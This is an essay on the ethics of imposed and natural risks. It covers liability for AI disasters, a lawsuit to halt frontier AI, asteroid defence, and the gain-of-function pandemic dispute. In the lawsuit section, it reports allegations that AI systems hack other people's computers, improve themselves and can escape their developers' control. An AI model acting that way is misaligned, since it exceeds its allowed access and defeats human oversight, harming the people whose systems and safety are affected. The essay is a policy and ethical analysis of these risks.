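The threat of liability stops growing at 50,000 deaths, because that many would bankrupt the company. Liability therefore gives the owners no extra reason to prevent a disaster that would kill a million people. They would have a strong reason to prevent human extinction even without liability, because they would die too.

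Insurance has limits, as Fukushima showed. In November 2026, Anthropic warned in a stock market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, proposes making developers pay before a disaster happens. In work that became *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due out in 2027, he argues that when a model causes harm that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that didn't happen. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

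Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, and a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss. At $10 million per death, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so its expected cost is $10 trillion / 10,000 = $1 billion. If courts award $10 billion for each near miss, the developer's expected payment is also $1 billion, so the developer has to take the disaster into account even though it could never pay for one.

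This works less well for extinction. With the same 10% chance of a near miss, the expected payment for a company worth $500 billion is at most $50 billion, which would cover an extinction risk of about 1 in 1.6 million. To cover a risk of 1 in 10,000, a court would have to award $80 trillion after a near miss. Some disasters might also happen without a near miss first.

American law would be another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a limit that Weil wants them to relax. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The July break-in looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but a punitive award of nine times the value of the stolen test answers would not deter OpenAI. The Institute's bill doesn't address near misses.

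Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule would be enough. Society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do, but a developer that expects lawsuits has a reason not to investigate thoroughly, or not to publish what it finds. Strict liability might reduce the incentive not to investigate, since the developer would pay whether or not it knew of the danger. But the developer's findings could still help victims prove that the model caused the harm.

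He concludes that the government urgently needs to regulate in advance, by giving public bodies or neutral experts the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026 falls well short of this. It calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timetable or penalty, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports.

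### The suit to halt frontier development

Courts can also act before any disaster by issuing an injunction, an order to stop. On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the San Francisco Superior Court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. It would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the filing, and from letting AI systems independently direct or carry out research into more capable ones.

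The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, not on strict liability. The nonprofits therefore don't need to show that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, but they do need to show that the companies' business practices break the law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- developing AI that improves itself
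- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance, citing past break-ins and potential future harm. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). This is a small injury for a case about human extinction, but they presumably included it because courts usually require plaintiffs to have lost something already, and being at risk along with everyone else may not count.

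Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

State governments have made narrower requests. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Claims Journal also reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that such models share human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. It also argued that any rules should apply to the whole industry. The nonprofits' injunction would come closer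 to covering the whole industry than Florida's would, but it would bind only five developers, and others could keep building.

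## Asteroids and other natural hazards that could be prevented

A judge can order a company to stop training a model, but nobody can order an asteroid to change course. A government may be able to push one aside, though, and a government that could do this and declines has chosen to let people run the risk. Four conditions have to hold before it makes sense to describe a natural hazard this way:

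1. Somebody knows about the danger, or could find out without much trouble.
2. Somebody has the means to avert the harm, or at least most of it.
3. The cost is bearable.
4. Somebody with the means also has a duty to use them.

For nearly all of history, asteroids met none of these conditions. Telescopes and rockets have changed that for some asteroids within a single lifetime.

### What a search can settle

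The average intervals in this table come from The Planetary Society's *Will an asteroid hit Earth?*, Popular Science's *How often do asteroids come near Earth?* and BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *These are NASA's top 5 biggest asteroid threats*.

| Size of asteroid | Average interval between impacts | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Like the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908 | 500 to 1,000 years | 10% to 18% |
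| Over 140 metres | 25,000 years | 0.4% |
| Over 1 kilometre | 500,000 years | 0.02% |
| About 10 kilometres, like the one that killed the dinosaurs | 100 million years | 0.0001% |

In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro put the threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across. An asteroid that size would probably end agriculture for a time and kill more than a billion people. Extinction would probably take a much larger one. The odds of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth match Ord's estimate of 1 in a million per century, far below the ceiling on the background rate.

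In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years, and NASA passed that mark in 2011, according to SciTechDaily. In 2005 Congress asked it to find 90% of those over 140 metres across by the end of 2020. NASA missed that deadline, with more than half still unfound.

Searching for asteroids can lower the estimated risk of an impact even if none is deflected. Before the search, people could only assume the average odds, which for a kilometre-sized asteroid are about 1 in 5,000 per century. If astronomers find 95% of these asteroids and none of those will hit the Earth, the remaining risk is 5% of that, or about 1 in 100,000 per century. So a government that could pay for a search but doesn't can hardly use its ignorance as an excuse later.

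The known risk from asteroids can change quickly. Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, in December 2024. The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4* recounts that the estimated chance of it hitting the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1% and then fell to practically nothing. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes it as the most dangerous asteroid discovered in 20 years, and the first for which the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a threat notice.

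The estimate rose before it fell, even though the asteroid was going to miss all along, because better observations narrowed its possible positions before they excluded the Earth. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. With a few more observations, the line no longer touches the Earth, and the chance drops to zero.

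For another year, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found it again, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground to see. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon and will not hit the Earth in the next 100 years.

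In early 2025, officials knew of a 3.1% risk that an asteroid would hit Earth, and they did not launch a mission to deflect it. It would be a stretch to say they chose to run the risk, because they had almost eight years before the possible impact and kept tracking the asteroid. A mission based on the February estimate would have pushed an asteroid that was going to miss anyway.

### Deflection and its price

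NASA tested deflection in September 2022 with its DART mission. According to Astronomy's *An asteroid impact could wipe out a city*, the plan was to crash a 610-kilogram probe into the small moon of the asteroid Didymos at about 22,500 kilometres an hour. The impact shortened the moon's orbital period by about 33 minutes. So the second condition now holds for at least some small asteroids that astronomers find early enough.

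Some impacts may not be preventable. Sagan and Ostro pointed out that comets from the far edge of the solar system may give only a few months' warning, and thought that civilisation probably couldn't afford a defence against them.

Planetary defence is cheap so far. Astronomy magazine puts NASA's 2021 budget for it at $158 million, or 0.7% of the agency's total. It also gives the asteroid Bennu, which is 490 metres across, a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting the Earth on 24 September 2182. If an impact would kill 100 million people, which is a guess, that is about 37,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, preventing them would be worth $370 billion, far more than a mission like DART costs. But it is reasonable to wait before launching one, as long as somebody keeps watching Bennu and leaves enough time to act. Astronomers have a century and a half to improve the estimate, and they will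 most likely find that Bennu is harmless.

### Asteroids as weapons

Sagan and Ostro's less obvious reason for waiting was that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. With two colleagues, they calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer an asteroid called 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070. Few of the large asteroids known in 1994 would come close enough to be used this way. But preventing natural impacts requires a search for the rest, and once astronomers had catalogued nearly all of the 2,000 or so that they thought existed, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and send it at the Earth.

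Sagan and Ostro put the odds against discovering an asteroid on a catastrophic course during the 21st century at about 5,000 to 1. Deflection technology that removed this risk entirely would still make the world more dangerous if the chance of somebody using it to cause an equally bad impact was above 1 in 5,000 per century, or about 1 in 500,000 a year. They thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher. They cited Hitler as a leader whom the threat of retaliation would probably not have stopped, since in 1945 he ordered the destruction of what the German people needed to survive.

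They advised paying for the search but not developing deflection until someone found a threatening asteroid, since the warning would probably come decades ahead. Following this advice would mean accepting a small natural risk to avoid a larger imposed one, and a consequentialist could agree simply because the imposed risk is larger.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, disagrees in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. DART offers some reassurance, because its probe struck with the energy of about three tonnes of TNT, while the scheme for 1991 OA needed 60 million tonnes. Energy is only a rough guide to how far a blow moves an asteroid, but the gap is enormous. A government with 60 megatons of warheads could also attack its enemies directly, without waiting years for an asteroid that other countries' astronomers might be tracking. This argument is less reassuring if the attacker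 wants to kill everyone, the case that worried Sagan and Ostro most.

### Moving the impact to another country

A well-intentioned deflection can also do harm. DART changed the speed of its target, which is about 160 metres across, by about 2.7 millimetres a second. Over ten years, that adds up to roughly 850 kilometres, ignoring the way orbits can magnify small changes. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so a push of that size could leave an asteroid on course for the Earth but move the impact to a different country.

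Sagan and Ostro thought a prudent deflection would use a series of small explosions, because a single large one might break the asteroid apart. Each explosion would move the predicted impact point further across the globe, until the asteroid would miss the Earth. If a rocket failed halfway through, the asteroid would hit people it would otherwise have missed.

Suppose an asteroid will hit country A unless it is deflected, and nobody can be evacuated in time. Country A can launch a mission with a 90% chance of making the asteroid miss the Earth and a 10% chance of failing partway through the deflection, in which case the asteroid hits country B.

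| | Deaths if it hits A | Deaths if it hits B | Expected deaths without the mission | Expected deaths with the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is as crowded as A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| B is much more crowded | 1 million | 20 million | 1 million | 2 million |

A consequentialist would launch the mission in the first case but not the second. An ex ante contractualist who compares people one at a time would launch it in both, because each person in A's impact zone faces certain death, while each person in B's faces only a 10% chance of it.

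On the view that people have rights against imposed risk, the people of B have a complaint in both cases, because they were safe until A acted. The asteroid is a natural hazard to A, but A imposed the risk to B. A could not excuse itself by saying that the asteroid came from space, just as the mine owner in *Baird v Williamson* could not excuse himself by saying that the water he pumped into his neighbour's mine was natural.

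That doesn't make the mission wrong. Most people agree with Foot that the driver of a runaway tram may steer it away from five people and towards one. A's case is better in one respect, because the mission will probably save everyone. Hansson's idea of a fair system of risk-taking could also help justify the mission. No country knows where the next asteroid will fall, so all of them could agree in advance that each may deflect an asteroid at some risk to the others. If they were all equally crowded, the agreement would cut everyone's chance of dying in an impact by 90%. Without such an agreement, A would at least have to ask whether it could push the asteroid in a direction that moves the impact point across an ocean.

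### Misfortune and injustice

If A had the rockets and left them on the ground, it would have allowed its own citizens to die. The political theorist Judith Shklar gave a reason to count this as an injustice and not just bad luck in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990). She thought most philosophers recognised injustice only when somebody broke a rule. In *Giving Injustice Its Due*, a lecture that became part of the book, she took from Cicero the idea of passive injustice, which people commit by failing to prevent a wrong when they could. Her examples include a neighbour who ignores a wife-beater and a ruler who does nothing to prevent natural disasters or reduce their harm.

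In *Injustice and the Victim's Voice*, a review of Shklar's book, Yack (1991) explains that an earthquake is a misfortune, but that for Shklar it is also an injustice if less complacent officials could have prevented much of the suffering. She thought that whether people see a harm as unavoidable often depends on technology and ideology, and that victims tend to see it differently from the officials who might have prevented it.

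She would therefore have distrusted a list of four conditions. According to Yack, she denied that anyone can fix a stable line between misfortune and injustice, because nobody knows exactly which harms are preventable, and harms once considered misfortunes come to be seen as injustices as knowledge grows. The conditions do leave plenty to argue about, such as what cost is bearable. But without something like them, it is hard to tell a negligent official from an unlucky one, and victims can be wrong about what was possible.

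According to *Naturally and Socially Caused Inequalities*, Thomas Nagel claimed in "Justice and Nature" (1997) that social institutions are not responsible for inequalities that nature mainly causes. He was writing about inequality, but the claim seems to extend to disasters. If an asteroid destroys one province and spares the rest, the survivors are far better off than the victims, and on this view society's institutions would not be responsible for the difference. Those institutions might still have humanitarian reasons to help. Miklosi, in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, traces Nagel's political theory to the idea that inequalities can be unjust only if some agent is responsible for them.

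A critic can accept that idea and still blame the officials, because people can be responsible for what they fail to prevent. *Naturally and Socially Caused Inequalities* distinguishes causing an inequality from being answerable for it, and argues that nature's role in causing it does not affect who is answerable. *Natural and Social Inequality* (2016) keeps Nagel's distinction but bases it less on whether a cause is biological or social than on what society is morally responsible for. It also argues, against Nagel, that society can be responsible for an inequality even when relieving it would be very costly. If that also holds for disasters, the third condition excuses the officials less than it seems to.

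Consequentialists consider the distinction between natural and imposed risks mostly irrelevant. To them, officials who let an asteroid kill a million people to save money have acted as badly as officials who killed a million people to save the same amount. People who think doing harm is worse than allowing it would disagree, but perhaps by less than one might expect. Most of them already condemn parents who let their children starve, because parents have a special duty to feed their children. A government that has taken on the job of protecting its citizens has a similar duty.

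The consequentialist view can also count against spending money on asteroids. Sagan and Ostro averaged an estimated 1.5 billion deaths over 500,000 years and got 3,000 deaths a year. Smoking killed about 3 million people a year at the time, and diarrhoea and dehydration killed a similar number of small children. If every preventable death counts equally, campaigns against smoking might deserve the money first. At $300 million, the proposed search was still cheap. It would have cost about $1,000 for each of the 300,000 deaths expected over a century, before the cost of any deflection.

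Sagan and Ostro also considered the reply that the end of civilisation is a different kind of disaster from many separate deaths. They answered that anyone who believes this has to compare asteroids with other threats to civilisation, and that nobody had shown asteroids to be the worst.

### From Lisbon to "unnatural" disasters

People argued over what they could have prevented long before they could deflect asteroids. After the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, Voltaire wrote a poem that mourned a hundred thousand dead and attacked philosophers who claimed that all was well. *Paths of Providence* puts the death toll far lower, but estimates that only 3,000 of the city's 20,000 buildings were habitable afterwards.

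Rousseau blamed the tall, crowded houses and also objected to Voltaire's wish that the earthquake had struck a desert. He replied that earthquakes surely happen in deserts too, but nobody talks about them because they don't harm the gentlemen of the cities. He asked whether people expected to forbid earthquakes in a place by building a city there. He defended his earlier writing on human misery by saying that he had shown people how they caused their own misfortunes, and therefore how to avoid them.

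Rousseau reasonably blamed Lisbon's tall, crowded houses for many of the deaths in the 1755 earthquake, but it is hard to say who had chosen that risk. Thousands of people had built the city over centuries, and none of them had decided how crowded it should be. Few people at the time knew how to make a tall building safe in an earthquake. Pombal's engineers then rebuilt the centre with timber frames designed to withstand shaking. If a later government had returned to the old methods to save money, it would have had a much weaker excuse than the original builders.

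Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner made a modern version of Rousseau's argument in *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters* (1976). They noted that disasters had become more frequent over the previous fifty years and killed the most people in poor countries, although there was little sign that natural hazards had become worse, and concluded that people had become more vulnerable. Many researchers now avoid the phrase "natural disaster". In *Unnatural hazards*, Kelman and Golding explain that a disaster needs both a hazard and people who are vulnerable to it, so a natural hazard does not make the disaster natural.

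Treating vulnerability as a social failure works well for earthquakes and floods, where a richer or better-run town often loses far fewer people. It works less well for the largest asteroids. No building code would have protected people in the Middle Ages from a 10-kilometre asteroid, so their vulnerability to one was not a social failure. For an impact on that scale, human responsibility begins only when people can find the asteroid and move it.

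### A rubbish tip and a mudslide

The European Court of Human Rights has applied the same right to life to a human-made disaster and a natural one. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in April 1993, which buried the houses below and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of the man who brought the case. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier. The court held Turkey responsible even though the man's home had no planning permission, according to the court's factsheet *Environment and the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022).

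*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus where mudslides happen almost every year. In August 1999 a mudslide badly damaged the dam that protected the town. Between then and July 2000, officials received four warnings. A state agency, the Mountain Institute, asked for observation posts in the mountains to give early warning of mudslides, and the head of the district warned of possible record losses. The authorities set up no posts and allocated no money to repair the dam. On 18 July 2000 mud flooded part of the town. Residents went home the next morning, and at one o'clock a stronger mudslide destroyed the dam and part of a nine-storey block of flats. The official death toll was eight.

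Russia called the mudslide an act of God, the same defence that private defendants use after storms. A local court had accepted that nobody could have predicted or stopped it, because the dam could hold back only 500 cubic metres a second and the flow reached 2,000. The European court still found a violation, because a lookout could have given people time to leave even if no dam would have held. The authorities also could not use their ignorance of the timing as an excuse, since they had ignored repeated requests for the observation posts that would have provided a warning.

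The two rulings give governments different amounts of leeway.

| | *Öneryıldız* | *Budayeva* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | A rubbish tip | Mudslides |
| Leeway in choosing precautions | Wide, but the state must regulate how dangerous sites are licensed, run and supervised | Wider, because the weather is beyond human control |
| When the duty applies | When a dangerous activity puts lives at risk | When a natural hazard is imminent and clearly identifiable, especially if it recurs where people live |
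| Right to life | Violated | Violated |
| Right to property | Violated | Not violated |

The court's reasoning in *Budayeva* comes close to the four conditions. The danger has to be identifiable, the state's duty depends on how far the risk can be reduced, and the burden on the state must not be impossible or disproportionate. But the court also said that the duty depends on the origin of the threat, which looks like a separate reason to require less of the state when a hazard is natural.

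There is a practical reason to give governments more leeway over natural hazards. A government can close a rubbish tip or refuse to license it, but it has no such option with a mudslide, so it nearly always has one more way to prevent a human-made disaster than a natural one, and often a cheaper one. If that is the whole explanation, the leeway should shrink as people get better at controlling a natural hazard. A government with a tested way to deflect an asteroid would then deserve little more leeway than one with a leaking tip.

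The fourth condition is harder to meet for asteroids than for mudslides. The court requires states to protect people within their jurisdiction, and Shklar described passive injustice as a failure of citizens and officials towards their own society. Only a few space agencies could deflect an asteroid, and the asteroid might be heading for a country without one. A consequentialist would say that whoever can save those people should, and a contractualist could hardly justify to them a principle that let a capable country stand by when helping required little sacrifice. But under the rule in *Budayeva*, a European government that let the asteroid hit another continent would probably not have breached any duty to the people killed there.

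## Pandemics from nature and from laboratories

An asteroid impact is clearly natural, but the origin of a new disease is often unclear. The same virus could jump to humans from an animal in a market or escape from a laboratory freezer, and it would kill the same people either way. Pandemics are therefore the closest real-life equivalent of an experiment that changes only the origin of a harm while holding the harm fixed.

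Experts mostly expect the worse pandemics to come from people. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, in which the estimated chance of a pandemic ending humanity before 2100 was 0.05% for a natural one and 2% for an engineered one. Ord's estimates for a century were 0.01% and about 3%. These are guesses, and the figures for engineered pandemics mix accidents with deliberate attacks. Researchers can at least count recorded laboratory accidents, though the records are patchy.

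### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

The dispute began when two research teams altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. The teams wanted to know whether it could gain the ability to do so. This was gain-of-function research, a broad term for experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. Most such research is harmless, and the dispute is about the small part that could produce a pandemic.

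Flu researchers voluntarily suspended some of these experiments in 2012. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for certain work on influenza and two coronaviruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with a calculation:

1. American high-containment laboratories reported 4 accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
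2. An infected worker has a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak that spreads around the world. The chance of a pandemic is therefore 0.2% × 5% = 0.01% to 0.2% × 60% = 0.12% per laboratory-year, which they round to 0.1%.
3. Flu pandemics have infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion. If the virus killed between 1% and 60% of those infected, between 17 million and 1.6 billion people would die.
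4. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the deaths gives roughly 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

The published range for the third step is 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The 2 million looks like an error, because a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths is only 200 expected deaths, while the same chance of 17 million deaths is 1,700, close to the published 2,000.

Spread over 7 billion people, the final range gives each person between a 1 in 3.5 million and a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying because of one laboratory's work in one year. The lower risk would easily meet the European railway standard of 1 in 100,000. The higher risk is twice the British limit for people living beside a large industrial plant, and it would apply to everyone on Earth.

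Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that their figures might be too high, because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people and many laboratories take extra precautions. The figures might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes high-containment ones look safer than they are, and because some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

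### Once in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two H5N1 teams, used the same accident reports but reached a very different estimate. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he estimated that his ten-worker laboratory in Rotterdam would cause an infection that spread to others far less often than once every 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, quotes the observation that this period is more than twice the age of the universe.

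The two estimates of how often an infection spreads differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table shows the sources of that difference and the replies in Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Lowers the estimate by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which there were none, and count per worker | 14 times | The record is too short to show that the rate is low, and many authorised workers rarely enter the laboratory |
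| Better containment and training | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated workers | 3 times | The accident rate already reflects vaccination, and a vaccine may not work on an altered virus |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 times | 5 to 8 times at best |
| Quarantine | 100 times | The number is arbitrary, and again somebody has to notice |
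| The virus spreads less well in people than pandemic flu | 2 times | Nobody can know this before doing the experiment |

The first reply relies on a standard statistical rule. If something has not happened in 2,044 laboratory-years, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 / 2,044, or 0.15% a year, which is close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

The bigger problem is that Fouchier multiplies together each safeguard's chance of failing, as if the failures were independent. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless or didn't know what it contained. A mistake like that bypasses the airtight cabinets, the vaccinations and the quarantine all at once. If there were only a one in a million chance each year that a mislabelled sample infected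 someone in another building, and a 5% chance that the infection then spread, that alone would cause an outbreak every 20 million years on average, more than a thousand times as often as Fouchier's estimate for all causes combined.

Fouchier has a point that an average for American laboratories is a poor guide to the risk at one unusually careful laboratory in Rotterdam. But a government deciding whether to fund a whole field of research needs to know about the careless laboratories too. Fouchier also declared that he works in this field and holds a related patent, which doesn't make him wrong but is a good reason to have someone else choose the factors of 100.

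Fouchier's claim that the altered viruses might not spread well in people also weakens the case for making them. He had earlier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that if only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would be a quarter of their estimate, which is still very high. But health officials who used the experiments to decide which wild viruses to worry about would be wrong three times out of four.

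### The 2016 assessment

During the funding pause, the US government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment, which Casagrande (2016) summarised in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. According to the assessment, only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Most altered viruses would be less dangerous than the natural 1918 flu, but some could be worse than any natural strain yet identified. The comparison with the 1918 flu is not very reassuring, since that flu killed tens of millions of people.

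Casagrande also concluded that theft and sabotage deserve as much attention as accidents. Some of the coronavirus research was essential for developing and testing treatments, but researchers could use safer methods to answer other questions.

The assessment measured how much more risk comes from research on the altered viruses than from research on unaltered ones. That is the right comparison for a funding agency choosing between two experiments, but the total risk also matters to people living near the laboratory or anywhere else.

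*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses an estimate from Gryphon's full report that, each year, there is a 0.002% to 0.1% chance that an accident in American research of this kind causes a pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four because it assumes that three-quarters of the research happens elsewhere. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or between 1.6% and 55% over a century. The independent assessment therefore left the size of the risk largely unsettled, but it does not support using a figure like Fouchier's for the whole field.

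In NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group of the US government's biosecurity advisers found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, but that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks.

### Deaths the research might prevent

Defenders of the research say it could save people from natural pandemics by showing which wild viruses to watch and helping to prepare vaccines. Fouchier adds that natural flu pandemics have occurred roughly every 30 years, so the next pandemic is far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. That may well be true, but using it to justify the research would repeat the sheer size fallacy, unless the research makes natural pandemics less deadly.

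Suppose a natural flu pandemic kills 3 million people every 30 years, an average of 100,000 a year. A laboratory that cut this toll by 2% would save 2,000 people a year, enough to offset Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the deaths it would cause. At their highest estimate, 1.4 million a year, even abolishing natural flu pandemics would not make up for the deaths the laboratory caused.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, doubt that such experiments have much benefit. Vaccine developers have mostly managed without knowing in detail how a virus spreads. Most of the H5N1 sequences that Lipsitch and Galvani examined from a major public database were more than eight months old when they became publicly available, so even a perfect list of warning signs would often reveal a threat too late. Lipsitch and Inglesby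 add that the money could pay for other research. The safer experiments that are displaced can also have unforeseen benefits, just as the dangerous ones can.

### Bystanders who never enrolled

Lipsitch and Galvani base their ethical argument on the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. The code requires that an experiment's risk never exceed its humanitarian importance, and that the experiment promise useful results that researchers can't get in any other way. Lipsitch and Galvani think these rules should apply even more strongly when an experiment endangers the public. A volunteer in a vaccine trial has heard about the risks, agreed to them and can leave. It would be odd if researchers owed less to a bystander to the H5N1 experiments, who has none of these protections.

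By one estimate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one accidental infection. If one in ten such infections spread widely, the chance of a pandemic would be about 2%. No ethics committee would approve a trial that carried a 2% chance of killing millions of people who were not taking part.

The best-known rule in the Nuremberg Code is that subjects must consent, but Lipsitch and Galvani don't extend this requirement to bystanders. Doing so would stop even ordinary research on wild flu, because no laboratory could get permission from everyone on Earth. They require only that the experiment be worth the risk and that there be no safer way to learn the same thing.

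This leaves bystanders with less protection than volunteers. In a medical trial, an ethics committee weighs the risks and benefits, but researchers still can't enrol anyone who says no. Bystanders would have their risks weighed but couldn't refuse them. Lipsitch and Galvani partly make up for this by asking for an international discussion not dominated by the people who fund and perform the research. Someone who thinks imposed risks need the agreement of those exposed would want more than a discussion, but a consequentialist could accept the argument as it stands.

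### 1977 and COVID-19

An H1N1 flu strain that appeared in 1977 infected people around the world until 2009. Lipsitch and Galvani cite it as a likely laboratory accident. Fouchier replies that nobody knows what happened, and that researchers at the time used little containment and tested both weakened and wild strains on people. That is a fair reason not to treat 1977 as evidence about modern laboratories. But if the strain escaped from a trial on volunteers, people still released it, and it matters little morally that this happened in a clinic rather than a laboratory.

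The origin of COVID-19 is also unresolved. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article on American research policy, reports that some people suspect researchers modified the virus, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. An unmodified virus may also have infected a researcher who was studying it. In that case, the outbreak would be a research accident even though the virus was natural.

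If investigators proved that a laboratory was responsible, the families of the dead could hold it to account and demand an explanation, an apology and compensation. The laboratory's blame would depend on its precautions, but under a rule like the one in *Rylands v Fletcher* it would owe compensation even if it had been careful. No laboratory could pay in full, because at $10 million per life, the roughly 7 million officially recorded deaths come to $70 trillion.

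Proof that the virus came from animals would not clear everyone of blame. If officials had ignored warnings that a live animal market could spread disease, they would be in much the same position as the Russian authorities who ignored requests for mudslide lookouts. Lipsitch and Galvani noted in 2014 that most live bird markets in China remained open while another bird flu, H7N9, kept infecting people. Any official who concealed early cases would have wronged the people who then caught the disease, wherever the virus came from.

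Knowing the origin would also improve estimates of future risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that laboratories cause a pandemic once every 50 years or once every 5,000 years, on average. If a laboratory causes one within 50 years, she should become about 98% confident in the higher rate. If none does, her confidence should fall to about 27%. Because a single case can change the estimate this much, there is good reason to keep investigating.

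The duty to prepare for pandemics doesn't depend on whether COVID-19 came from a market or a laboratory. Vaccines, hospital beds and early warning systems work against a virus from either source. Safer laboratories and safer markets each reduce the risk from only one source, but both places were dangerous before COVID-19, and proving that one of them caused it would not make the other safe.

### American policy since 2025

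In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 told agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". Agencies suspended 40 projects that year, according to 虎嗅网. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026 and replaced rules from 2024. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously damage society and has a substantial risk of outcomes such as making a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat (United States Government, 2026). Projects that only might have such outcomes need review by a new independent body. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition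 of its kind.

The ban covers "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, which could in theory threaten all life on Earth. It also covers reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu. Although that virus came from nature, a laboratory would almost certainly be responsible if anyone caught it today.

The policy's reasoning is not entirely consistent. It describes the banned research as never worth the risk "in any circumstance", but it includes a footnote with instructions to weigh the potential benefits for new medical treatments. Lipsitch, who had argued for the 2014 pause, told reporters that the new policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

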